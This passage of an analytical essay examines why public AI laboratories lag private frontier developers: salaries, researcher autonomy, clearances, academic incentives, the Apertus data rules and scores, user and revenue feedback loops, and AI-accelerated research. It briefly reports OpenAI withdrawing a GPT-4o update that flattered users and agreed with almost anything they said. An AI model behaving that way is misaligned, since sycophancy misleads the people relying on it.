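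A fully state-owned laboratory is therefore at a persistent disadvantage because it doesn't offer equity. This matters most to people who expect to become rich but aren't yet. According to jhallard, many of the core researchers at frontier companies already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. He thinks they care more about the mission, their standing and working on interesting problems.

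### Who gets to run a large experiment

The third complaint, about authority, has some support from the history of the field. Alec Radford had no doctorate when he led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said researchers with an idea could use the company's training cluster without approval. He also said multi-head latent attention, a technique that greatly reduces the memory a model needs while answering, began as one young researcher's personal interest. DeepSeek then built a team around it and spent months making it work.

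Scientists who want time on a public supercomputer usually have to submit a proposal to a panel of experts. This is a sensible way to share a machine among many fields, but it works badly for frontier AI, where, according to jhallard, teams make critical decisions under extreme time pressure and often can't explain why an experiment succeeded. A proposal that admitted its authors couldn't explain their results would probably score poorly, and by the time the panel had approved a better-argued one, the idea might be out of date.

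Public laboratories sometimes let young researchers lead, as Apertus shows. Alejandro Hernández-Cano and Alexander Hägele, the first two names on its 2025 technical report, are early-career researchers at EPFL. They had a large say in how to train the model but little control over the shared Alps supercomputer, and more authority within the project would not have changed that.

Private laboratories also ration compute. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, said when he resigned in 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough. No company lets a new graduate start a $500 million training run without approval. But unlike in a state-funded laboratory, one manager can approve a promising experiment in an afternoon and has the chips to run it.

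A state could provide most of this freedom by giving the laboratory its own machine and letting the director allocate computing time, so slow committees are not an inevitable result of state funding. But formal freedom for researchers would not necessarily make officials comfortable with failed runs. The director would still have to explain expensive failures to auditors, and might ask for more paperwork in advance as protection.

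### Meta's very large offers

Meta is the best available test of whether high pay is enough, because it was not bound by public-sector pay rules. After its Llama 4 models disappointed in the spring of 2025, the company offered researchers at rival laboratories packages worth tens of millions of dollars, and reportedly far more in a few cases. It could also offer shares, and it had computing power equivalent to more than a million advanced chips and a founder whose votes gave him control of the company.

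Meta still hasn't caught up with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One researcher with a pay package reportedly worth more than $1 billion left in September after only a year, according to Kabir.

This is strong evidence that high pay isn't sufficient, since Meta had nearly everything else that money could buy. It doesn't show that pay is unnecessary, because Meta might have fallen further behind without those offers. Eighteen months may also be too short for a new team to overtake companies that were already improving fast. jhallard's explanation is that a successful laboratory depends on a particular combination of researchers, leaders and mission, which a highly paid group of talented people may never find.

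OpenAI and Anthropic first attracted people through their missions. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shares to give. Wojciech Zaremba, one of its founders, told Wired in 2016 that he had turned down offers of two to three times his market value to join. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety, when leaving looked like a financial mistake.

These cases are encouraging for public laboratories, which also can offer a mission but no shares. But OpenAI also paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to its tax filings, which is over six times today's limit for senior federal scientists. Its mission brought in the first few dozen people, but OpenAI did not rely on that alone to recruit the next thousand. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, partly because it expected to need billions of dollars for computers and for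 attracting and keeping staff.

A public laboratory also has to compete with what researchers can do at a leading company. Frazier (2026) notes in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that OpenAI's researchers work with models months ahead of anything the public can use. The median researcher there has AI agents that do the equivalent of 3.1 days of human work for each day the researcher works. Someone who moved to a new public laboratory would lose those tools, whatever the salary.

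### Does Europe lack people or machines?

Some advocates of public AI argue that Europe already owns enough supercomputers. The largest, JUPITER, is easily powerful enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, yet no European public laboratory has built a model as good for its time. If the advocates are right, the laboratories must be short of something else, and pay and autonomy are the obvious candidates. On this view, Europe should spend its next billion euros on researchers and give them control of the machines it has.

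There is good evidence that the researchers state-funded laboratories need do exist. In late 2024, OpenAI hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai from Google DeepMind's Zurich office to open its own office there, and Meta hired all three away about half a year later. They worked in the same city as ETH Zurich, one of the two universities behind Apertus, but the three American companies could offer them much more money and computing power than the university could.

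Mistral, in Paris, is the main difficulty for the argument. Its three founders left Google DeepMind and Meta in 2023, and they had shares, private salaries and complete authority over their training runs. Mistral has never led the field, so pay and autonomy together are evidently not enough, even at a private company.

DeepSeek also needed more than this argument accounts for. Its researchers had plenty of chips for experiments, while most European teams get a temporary share of a public machine. A researcher with full authority over a small allocation still can't run many experiments.

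The strength of the argument depends on which rival Europe wants to match. Better pay and faster decisions could plausibly help a public laboratory build a model like DeepSeek-V3, because Europe's computers are large enough to train one, but these changes could not make up for OpenAI's far larger compute budget.

### Clearances, nationality and the right to leave

A state with its own frontier laboratory would probably want to keep the models secret, which would limit whom it could hire. AISI can take almost any nationality for technical roles, but some posts require security clearance. Two of the common British clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in the country, and the more demanding one, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten. *Research Scientist*, an AISI vacancy on IT Jobs Watch for a chemical and biological weapons specialist, requires Developed Vetting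 and describes it as "largely restricted to UK nationals". The Alan Turing Institute wanted candidates eligible for the same clearance for its two-year post paying about £50,000.

American rules are stricter, since only citizens can normally hold a security clearance. According to the research group MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but a laboratory that required everyone to hold a clearance would have to turn away a large share of the best candidates.

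Requiring clearances only for secret projects would avoid some of this but would divide the staff. In a thought experiment about a government gradually taking control of Anthropic, jhallard expects classified work to create barriers between colleagues. Researchers without clearance could not see certain results, and those with it would have to be careful about what they said at lunch. Private laboratories also restrict access to their secrets, but they can choose to give a foreign researcher access without a change in the law.

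A government could waive these rules, as Britain largely has for AISI. But a government that nationalized a frontier laboratory for security reasons would find it very difficult to exempt the laboratory from security checks, so some version of this obstacle would persist. A public laboratory that published everything, like the Swiss one, would avoid it.

A state also can't stop people from leaving. California doesn't enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor, so researchers there can change employers whenever they like. Private developers such as Meta lose people this way too, but they can answer a rival's offer within days. A public laboratory that needed a finance ministry's permission would often respond too late. Its government could let the director match offers immediately, or delay part of everyone's pay to encourage them to stay. But these measures couldn't make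 an unhappy researcher have good ideas, and as long as private competitors existed, they would keep trying to recruit the laboratory's best people.

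## Academic incentives and public-service mandates

Universities run many state-funded laboratories and promote researchers for publishing papers, supervising doctorates and having new ideas under their own names. Critics call these rewards academic incentives. A public-service mandate is a duty a laboratory has because the public pays for it, such as publishing its work, using only lawful data, serving speakers of small languages or giving everyone equal access.

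Academic incentives and public-service mandates both lead a laboratory to do things that a company wouldn't, so people often confuse them. If a government tells a laboratory to build the strongest model it can and the staff write papers instead, academic incentives have diverted them from the goal. If a laboratory spends much of its compute on languages with few speakers because its founders required that, it is pursuing a different goal. New promotion rules could solve the problem of academic incentives but wouldn't change a laboratory's mandate.

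### What an academic career rewards

Training a large model takes months of cleaning data, testing settings and fixing crashes. Little of this work is new enough to publish, and a doctoral student who spends a year on it may get only a place in a long list of authors.

Published research usually comes from much smaller projects. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper had five authors and used four GPUs, about a thousandth of the number used to train Apertus. In a survey of 229 first authors, the median project took four months. Only 1.5% of the papers concerned software tools or infrastructure, while 47% proposed new algorithms.

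The GPU figure is probably too low, since nearly half of the authors whose answers the researchers could check had used more GPUs than their papers reported. Company papers also used about as many GPUs as university papers, so conferences reward small, novel projects wherever the authors work. But a company can promote someone for work that never appears in a paper.

For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open model projects, including public institutes, volunteer groups and companies such as Meta. They concluded that preparing data gets far less attention and money than training models, although a model's quality depends heavily on it. A member of Masakhane, a research community for African languages, said that releasing work openly brings citations, which academics need for their careers. Someone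 from the Beijing Academy of AI said that openness helps it recruit people who might otherwise join companies. Academic credit is therefore a way for laboratories that can't offer shares to attract staff.

These interviews record developers' opinions but don't measure how much academic incentives weaken a model. The evidence from Apertus is mixed. Its 2025 report lists about 100 people alphabetically within each group, so nobody gets the usual credit of a first author. But team members also published around 20 separate papers on parts of the work, and they used several of their own inventions in the model, including a new activation function, a small mathematical step repeated throughout the network's layers. The new design and training method made small test models more efficient, so the search for novelty seems to have helped in this case.

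Some of the routine tuning went less well. The learning rate controls how far each update moves a model's parameters. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that the tight schedule kept them from working out the right value for a model of this size. They suspect they set it too low for the 70-billion-parameter version, which improved less than expected near the end of training. Finding the best learning rate for one model earns little academic credit, but a company with the same deadline might have made the same mistake.

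### Many grants and many small models

Public funders also tend to divide their compute among many projects. In Europe, separate teams used public supercomputers to train models for French, Finnish, Swedish, Norwegian and Italian. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that splitting scarce public resources this way left no team with enough compute for a frontier model. They support public AI, and some work on European projects, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

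A grant can divide the work as well as the compute, as in the German project OpenGPT-X. A researcher at the Fraunhofer institute IAIS and his supervisor began the proposal in 2021, hoping to build an open version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The grant agreement fixed the role of each of the ten participating organizations. The technical university in Dresden, for example, handled evaluation. When the field changes, as it did after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, a company can move people to a new task, but a consortium may first have to renegotiate its agreement.

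OpenGPT-X used 800,000 GPU-hours to train Teuken-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Public teams in Spain and Italy trained models of the same size, Salamandra and Minerva. When the Apertus team tested all three on coding and mathematics, Teuken averaged 28%, Salamandra 19% and Minerva 15%. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger, averaged 60%.

Europe has since begun to pool its resources. OpenEuroLLM, a project of 20 institutions, now has more than 10 million GPU-hours on four supercomputers, about as much as Switzerland alone set aside for its own AI initiative. Tan and colleagues describe the quality of the models so far as "still unremarkable" compared with the leading open model families.

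Fragmentation can help explain why Europe has no public equivalent of DeepSeek, but not why it has no public equivalent of OpenAI. On chips as fast as those used to train Apertus, DeepSeek-V3's final training run would take about 3.2 million GPU-hours, as much as four projects like Teuken. A run the size of xAI's Grok 4 would take around 480 million GPU-hours, as much as 600 Teukens and far more than all of Europe's public language projects combined.

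Public grants may also favor using models over building them. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) analyzed 104,226 scientific papers that cite AI models and found that public funding was correlated with using models unchanged, while private funding was correlated with adapting them or building on them. The correlation doesn't establish cause, and most of the papers come from scientists who need a tool, not from laboratories that train large models. China is also a counterexample. It had the highest share of publicly funded papers, yet the share that adapted or built on models stayed stable there while it fell in richer countries, so public funding evidently doesn't have to discourage people from building models.

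### The rules behind Apertus

The Apertus team accepted several restrictions that most private developers don't. The most unusual concerns websites that refuse AI training. A site can publish a file, robots.txt, that lists the pages that crawlers, or automated programs, may not collect. Careful developers obey this file when they collect a page, but they usually keep the page if the owner later changes the file to exclude it.

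The Swiss team applied site owners' more recent crawling preferences to pages that had already been collected. In January 2025, it downloaded the robots.txt file of every site it could reach among the million English and the million non-English web domains that contributed the most text. If a file blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted everything from that site, including pages that other people had collected as early as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the non-English text. The team kept the text from sites where it found no file.

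The team also used only code with permissive licenses, which allow almost any reuse. For post-training, it excluded data licensed only for noncommercial use and material from Reddit and Stack Exchange, whose licenses require people to share adaptations on the same terms. It did use answers written by Meta's and Alibaba's open-weight models, so these rules still allowed it to learn from stronger systems. To keep Apertus from reciting copyrighted text, the team left about 2% of the tokens out of the training objective. The model then could not repeat most test passages even after seeing them 128 times, though it still memorized famous works such as Shakespeare's plays.

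Apertus's pre-training text covers 1,811 languages, and its post-training examples cover 149. The team wrote or collected almost 47,000 examples for Romansh, a Swiss national language with about 60,000 speakers. As a result, Apertus translates between Romansh and German better than Llama 3.3 70B. Xu and colleagues kept the same data rules for Apertus 1.5 in 2026.

### Test results

The table shows average scores from the 2025 report, in percent. OLMo 2 comes from Ai2, an American nonprofit.

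| Model | Openness | Knowledge and common sense | Coding and mathematics | Reasoning and following instructions | Cultural knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Fully open | 63.4 | 54.4 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Fully open | 68.0 | 56.7 | 75.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 68.4 | 74.3 | 83.8 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Open-weight | 68.8 | 74.6 | 79.4 | 66.8 |
| Apertus 8B | Fully open | 58.8 | 44.2 | 56.0 | 58.6 |
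| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight | 59.2 | 60.0 | 63.9 | 58.2 |

Apertus 70B scores about 20 points below open-weight models of similar size in coding and mathematics, and 18 to 22 points below them in reasoning and following instructions. It also scores lower than OLMo 2 in three of the four categories, although OLMo 2 is just as open and has fewer than half as many parameters, so releasing everything can't be the main reason for Apertus's low scores. However, OLMo 2 is mostly an English model, and Apertus scores higher on cultural knowledge, where the tests include questions in dozens of languages.

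The smaller Apertus model does better against its rivals. It matches Llama 3.1 8B on knowledge and cultural questions but trails it by 16 points in coding and mathematics.

### How much do the data rules explain?

Some members of the Apertus team tested whether respecting opt-outs makes a model perform worse. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compares two models with 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. One was trained on a standard collection of web text, and the other on the same collection without the sites that had opted out. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the unrestricted model averaged 42.5% and the restricted one 42.8%, so respecting opt-outs caused no measurable loss in performance. Also removing 1,158 news publishers barely changed the result, probably because other sites repeat the same facts and sometimes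 the same articles.

The restricted model did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims written to fool it. In a separate experiment, the researchers continued training a model with and without the blocked medical sites. Leaving out the sites noticeably reduced the model's medical knowledge.

A large model might lose more than these small ones did, for two reasons. The small models scored 32% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects where guessing gives 25%, so their scores could hardly reveal the effect of the missing data. Both models were also trained on public web pages, whereas a leading company may have books, licensed archives and its own users' conversations. The experiment therefore measures the effect of removing opted-out web pages, not the whole difference between Apertus's data and OpenAI's.

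Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the license rule for post-training data on the 8-billion-parameter model. The average over 13 tests fell from 46.6% to 43.5% (the report itself gives 44.3% and 41.7%, but those are the scores on just one of the tests). The whole drop came from two versions of MMLU, while scores on English mathematics and coding tests rose slightly. The rule therefore doesn't explain the areas where Apertus is weakest.

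The license rule for pre-training data might have made Apertus worse at programming. Code made up only about 3% of the text for the first four-fifths of training and about 8% for the rest, while Meta reported about 17% for Llama 3. Requiring permissive licenses limits how much code is available, but nobody has trained a version of Apertus without that limit to measure the effect. The team could have repeated the code it had, so the low share was partly a choice.

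It is easier to estimate how much covering so many languages lowered test scores. If the team had replaced the 40% of its text in other languages with English, code and mathematics, it would have had 1.67 times as much text in those three categories. Under the equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted to test scores, the same increase in compute would raise a score of 50% to about 54%. The real loss is probably smaller, since some of what models learn from one language helps in another.

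The two sizes of Apertus give further evidence that the data rules are not the main problem. Before post-training, Apertus 8B scored 61.6% on MMLU and Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.4%, while Apertus 70B scored 65.2% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 75.9%. The same data rules applied to both Apertus models, but only the larger one fell far behind. Missing documents may hurt a larger model more because it can absorb more rare facts. But a badly chosen learning rate would produce the same pattern, and the Apertus team already suspected that theirs was badly chosen.

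Much of the gap in mathematics and coding probably comes from post-training. Most of the rival models were trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and Apertus was not. Apertus 1.5 added this step under the same data rules, and Xu and colleagues report that it beats its predecessor on nearly every test. The evidence suggests that the rules lost Apertus a few points out of 20, though the effect of the code licenses is the main unknown.

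### Is a frontier ranking the wrong test?

Defenders of public AI see openness and lawful data as the purpose of a model like Apertus. Its makers never meant it to compete with OpenAI's models. Xu and colleagues describe AI built "in the open, by public institutions, on documented data" as the alternative to depending on a few providers. Tan and colleagues add that users can lose access to a company's model if the company's plans change. In April 2026, for example, Alibaba ended the free version of its programming assistant Qwen Code.

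Taxpayers also have a claim to what they paid for. A developer at the National Library of Norway told Linåker and colleagues that the library releases whatever it is allowed to because the government pays for it. Publishing training data helps research too. Outside researchers found that some rare tokens make models fail in strange ways, apparently because the models had hardly seen them in training. Anyone can check this explanation if the training text is public, and an Ai2 researcher said the finding had helped improve the institute's later models.

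Critics reply that most people choose the stronger model, whatever its makers disclose. Tan and colleagues concede much of this. In late January 2026, Llama 3.1 8B had about 6 million downloads a month, compared with 170,000 for Ai2's fully open OLMo 3 7B. Download counts are a rough measure, and no government runs Ai2. Researchers' choices are stronger evidence, since researchers should benefit most from seeing the training data. Hao and colleagues found that researchers most often used Meta's Llama models, which are released without their training data.

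Users choose open models that are good enough. LAION, a nonprofit that trained its models on public supercomputers, had about 14 million monthly downloads of CLAP, which connects sounds with text. Tan and colleagues see this as proof that publicly supported work can match private work. The downloads also support the critics' case, because LAION's models became popular by being as good as the private ones.

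As its defenders argue, a frontier ranking can't show whether Apertus has fulfilled its mandate. The team's own aim of catching up with open-weight models is a fairer test, because a public model helps few people if most prefer to download a free one from Meta or Alibaba.

### Which duties could a state drop?

Academic incentives are a contingent cause of the lag, because a government could remove them from a nationalized laboratory fairly easily. It could hire full-time engineers and promote them for improving the model, whether or not they published. Some researchers would then stay away, because the chance to publish attracted them to public work. If the government took over an existing company, there would be few such incentives to remove.

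Fragmentation is also avoidable in a single country, because one ministry can give one team all the compute. It is harder to avoid in the European Union, where member states expect joint spending to benefit their own institutions and languages. Even OpenEuroLLM, which was meant to pool resources, divides its work among 20 institutions.

Openness would matter more at the frontier than it does for Apertus. If a leading laboratory had to publish its methods, rivals could copy them immediately while keeping their own methods secret, so the laboratory would struggle to stay ahead. A government could drop the publication requirement, and almost certainly would if it nationalized a laboratory for security reasons.

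The duty to serve speakers of small languages is harder to drop, especially in a country like Switzerland that has four national languages. But a well-funded laboratory would not have to trail because of it. Apertus would have needed 25 trillion tokens to keep 40% of its text in languages other than English and still train on as much English, code and mathematics as a 15-trillion-token run without those languages. At the rental prices used earlier, the extra compute would have cost $6 million to $12 million.

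Legal duties are more flexible than they seem. A state can buy licenses from publishers or change its copyright law. In the United States, copyright owners can sue the federal government for compensation but can't get a court order to stop the infringement, so a federal laboratory has more protection than a company. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for defense or national security.

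A public body can't easily take data first and settle the claims later. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books it had downloaded, a mistake it could afford because it was growing so fast. A minister who approved the same downloads would be breaking laws the government enforces against everyone else, and would have to defend the decision in parliament. Officials would probably wait for the licenses, even if a private competitor had already trained on the books.

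## No products, no revenue: the missing feedback loops

Even if a government gave its laboratory enough chips, paid private-sector salaries and dropped every duty except building the strongest model, the laboratory would still have no customers. A private developer learns from its customers where its models fail, and uses the money they pay to buy chips for the next model. jhallard, a blogger who worked at a frontier laboratory, argues that feedback loops like these turn small differences between developers into "insurmountable leads". He describes one loop through users, another through revenue and investment, and a newer one in which a laboratory's own models speed up its research.

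A developer can overcome a rival's head start and larger user base. Anthropic released its chatbot after OpenAI and has had far fewer users, yet it now ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index. But a public laboratory without a product has none of the feedback loops that come from users and revenue, and money may replace some of them less well than others.

### What developers learn from users

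The usage loop runs as follows:

better model → more users → more examples of success and failure → better post-training → better model

Users show their preferences when they ask for another answer or press a thumbs-down button, and some report failures. When a model works as an agent, the developer can also keep a trace (a record of every action the model took) and see whether the user accepted the result.

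Some of the most detailed published evidence comes from Meta. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the team selected a varied sample of conversations, and no character could supply more than 3% of them. Annotators then compared pairs of possible replies. From these comparisons, a second model learned to give every reply a score, r, that fits this formula:

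P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If reply A scores one point more than reply B, the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator prefers A. The team trained the chat model to write higher-scoring replies and then tested it for a week on randomly chosen users.

Seven of the eight models that Meta released after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The share of instructions that the models followed rose from 59% to 85%.

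This is good evidence that the whole process works, but weaker evidence that the users' data made the difference. Meta did not train a version without the data, and the seven versions before launch also kept improving with only internal testers. Nie and colleagues found most user signals too noisy to rely on. They tried five and kept two: a thumbs-up, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They used these only to help select training examples, and the annotators' preferences remained the main reward. Engagement is also a poor measure of capability, since a character can be fun to talk to but bad at mathematics.

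Coding software provides a clearer signal, because a programmer either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported that it had trained its autocomplete model on these decisions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

User feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. OpenAI concluded that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

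The loop is therefore weakest at the step from use to reliable training data. Privacy commitments weaken that step further. OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on business customers' data by default, so some of the most valuable use brings in revenue but few training examples.

### DeepSeek improved before it had many users

DeepSeek shows that a laboratory can get close to the frontier without a large product. It released its R1 model and its mobile app in January 2025, and the app became popular only after the model did. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without any examples of human reasoning. R1-Zero's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%.

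A laboratory can use the same approach for agents. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a ByteDance model that operates computers through their graphical interfaces. In each cycle, the latest model attempts tasks and records its actions. The best records become examples for it to imitate, while weaker ones go into an earlier stage of training. The team then applies reinforcement learning to tasks with checkable results. The improved model generates the next batch of records, supplying data that would otherwise come from users.

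Training on automatically checked tasks works less well when no program can recognize a good result, as with legal advice or a difficult letter. Someone also has to choose the tasks, and a team without users may spend months on ones that don't matter to anyone. A public laboratory could pay annotators to judge open-ended answers, as Meta did, and hire lawyers or nurses to write realistic tasks. Developers that train on a stronger model's answers also benefit indirectly from that model's user feedback, but a laboratory that wanted to lead could not rely on this.

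A well-funded laboratory could therefore replace most of the feedback from product usage by paying for judgments of its model's answers, generating practice tasks and running its own user tests. It would have more trouble getting people to use a mediocre model for real work, as the weak uptake of Falcon suggests.

### Captive users and paying customers

A government could solve its laboratory's shortage of users by ordering agencies to adopt the laboratory's model. Hundreds of thousands of officials would then use it for letters, translations, software and case files. The laboratory could randomly assign them different versions of the model and measure how much they rewrote each draft before sending it. A company with paying customers might find this experiment harder to arrange.

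Government users of a state laboratory's model would be captive, because they couldn't switch to another supplier. Suppose an update makes a model worse at spreadsheets. If 5% of a private company's customers move that work to a competitor within a month, the company can measure how much the fault matters. In a ministry where everyone must use the model, some officials will complain, and others will quietly do the work by hand or use a private chatbot on their phones. The number of users stays the same, so the laboratory could easily assume they are satisfied.

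Having captive users does have one advantage, since dissatisfied people who can't leave may complain instead. The economist Albert Hirschman described these two responses, leaving (exit) and complaining (voice), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He had noticed that Nigeria's state railway kept losing freight to trucks without improving. Losing customers put little pressure on the managers because the treasury covered the losses, and the customers most likely to demand better service were the ones who left. If those customers had been unable to leave, they might have complained until something changed.

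Letting agencies choose another model would therefore help only if the laboratory lost something when they did. A state could give each agency a budget for AI and let it buy from anyone, so that part of the laboratory's income depended on agencies choosing its model. The state could also offer the laboratory's model free to the public, who could always use a different one.

These arrangements would restore most of the missing information, but only if the government let its ministries reject its own model. A government that founded the laboratory to avoid depending on foreign companies might not accept that. The laboratory also could not freely train on the tax, medical and police records that agencies hold, even if officials liked the model. The lack of users is a cause that governments can remove, but their habit of protecting a state laboratory from its users' judgment could well persist.

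### Income that grows with success

The revenue loop supplies money for compute:

better model → more paying customers → more revenue and investment → more compute → better model

Anthropic earned $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Most of this revenue came from charges for the tokens customers used, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Customers who trust a better model with more work therefore pay more immediately, without signing a new contract. In the same quarter, the company spent an amount equal to 58% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure.

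Suppose a company and a state laboratory each develop three generations of models. The company starts with $1 billion. Each of its models earns four times what it cost to develop, and after other expenses, half of that revenue is left to develop the next one. The government gives the state laboratory a total of $6 billion, fixed in advance and divided equally among the three generations.

| Generation | Company's development budget | Revenue from the model | State laboratory's budget |
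|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| 3 | $4 billion | $16 billion | $2 billion |

The state laboratory starts with twice the company's budget, but by the third generation it has only half. If compute differed by the same factor, the effect at that point would be modest. Under the equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted to test scores, doubling the compute of a model that scores 50% would raise its score to about 56%. But the ratio of the company's budget to the laboratory's doubles with every generation. By the sixth, the company would be spending 16 times as much, enough to raise the score from 50% to 72%.

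The example also shows the advantage of a grant. If the company's second model disappoints customers and earns only $2 billion, it has $1 billion left for the third, half as much as the state laboratory has. A fixed budget protects researchers from one unlucky training run, but it also protects them from the consequences of bad decisions.

Actual growth has been much faster than in the example. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, or $5.6 billion annualized. A government that had promised its own laboratory $5.6 billion a year would have seemed generous at the time, but a year later that amount would have paid for about seven weeks of Anthropic's compute.

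The main weakness of the revenue loop is that a company has to order compute years before it knows whether the resulting models will sell. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line. That would cover almost four years of compute at the third quarter's rate, but only about a sixth of the company's spending commitments. Its quarterly revenue growth had already slowed from 144% to 47%, and price cuts and discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million. If growth stopped, the commitments would remain, and investors would be less willing to cover them.

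A laboratory can reach the frontier without paying for itself. Google could fund its Gemini models from its advertising business, and a hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's early work. A government could provide the same support, so missing revenue doesn't have to hold state laboratories back, though Meta's example suggests that a rich sponsor isn't enough.

A company learns from its sales what customers value, and a grant doesn't provide that information. If customers pay more for coding than for poetry, the company can put more of its chips into coding. A ministry could instead ask experts, or raise the laboratory's budget when the model's test scores improved, though the second approach would give the laboratory a strong reason to train for the test. Contracts with agencies that were free to buy elsewhere would be a better substitute, because those agencies could leave if the model didn't meet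 their needs. The contracts would improve feedback from users for the same reason.

### AI that helps build the next model

In the research loop, a company uses its models before, or instead of, selling them:

better internal model → faster coding and experiments → better model sooner

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's stock-market filing puts the figure above 90% for September. In the second quarter, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality.

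Anthropic built an index to measure the parts of research and development beyond writing code, and introduced it in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI did, on a scale from none to full autonomy.

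By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The obvious weakness is that Claude rated Claude. 박정환 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary, notes that an outside check would require a common method and either a third party or another company's model to verify the ratings. The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude finished 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go

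1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with much of the remaining 74%, or smaller, because people have to check its work.

Employees' own estimates are higher. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI had roughly quadrupled their output, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold speedup could mean AI help is worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now, including time in meetings. It considers a speedup that large very unlikely.

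There are good reasons to distrust such polls. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and found it weak evidence because of its small sample and question framing (METR, 2026). In a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

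### An outside estimate of the speedup

The best independent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 times or 3 times.

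The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, where progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

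AI help is only one possible reason for the faster progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guesses AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. On these central estimates, Anthropic makes two years of progress at the old pace in one year, and would make 1.2 years' worth without the additional AI help. A laboratory that matched Anthropic in everything else but gained nothing from newer AI would therefore fall almost ten months further behind every year, measured at the old pace.

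People still choose most of the research goals, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's judgment in choosing them remains well below theirs. Both could limit the research loop. In one recurring test, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. In April 2026 it made the code 52 times as fast, whereas a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But the goal of that test is fixed, and deciding what to test next is harder.

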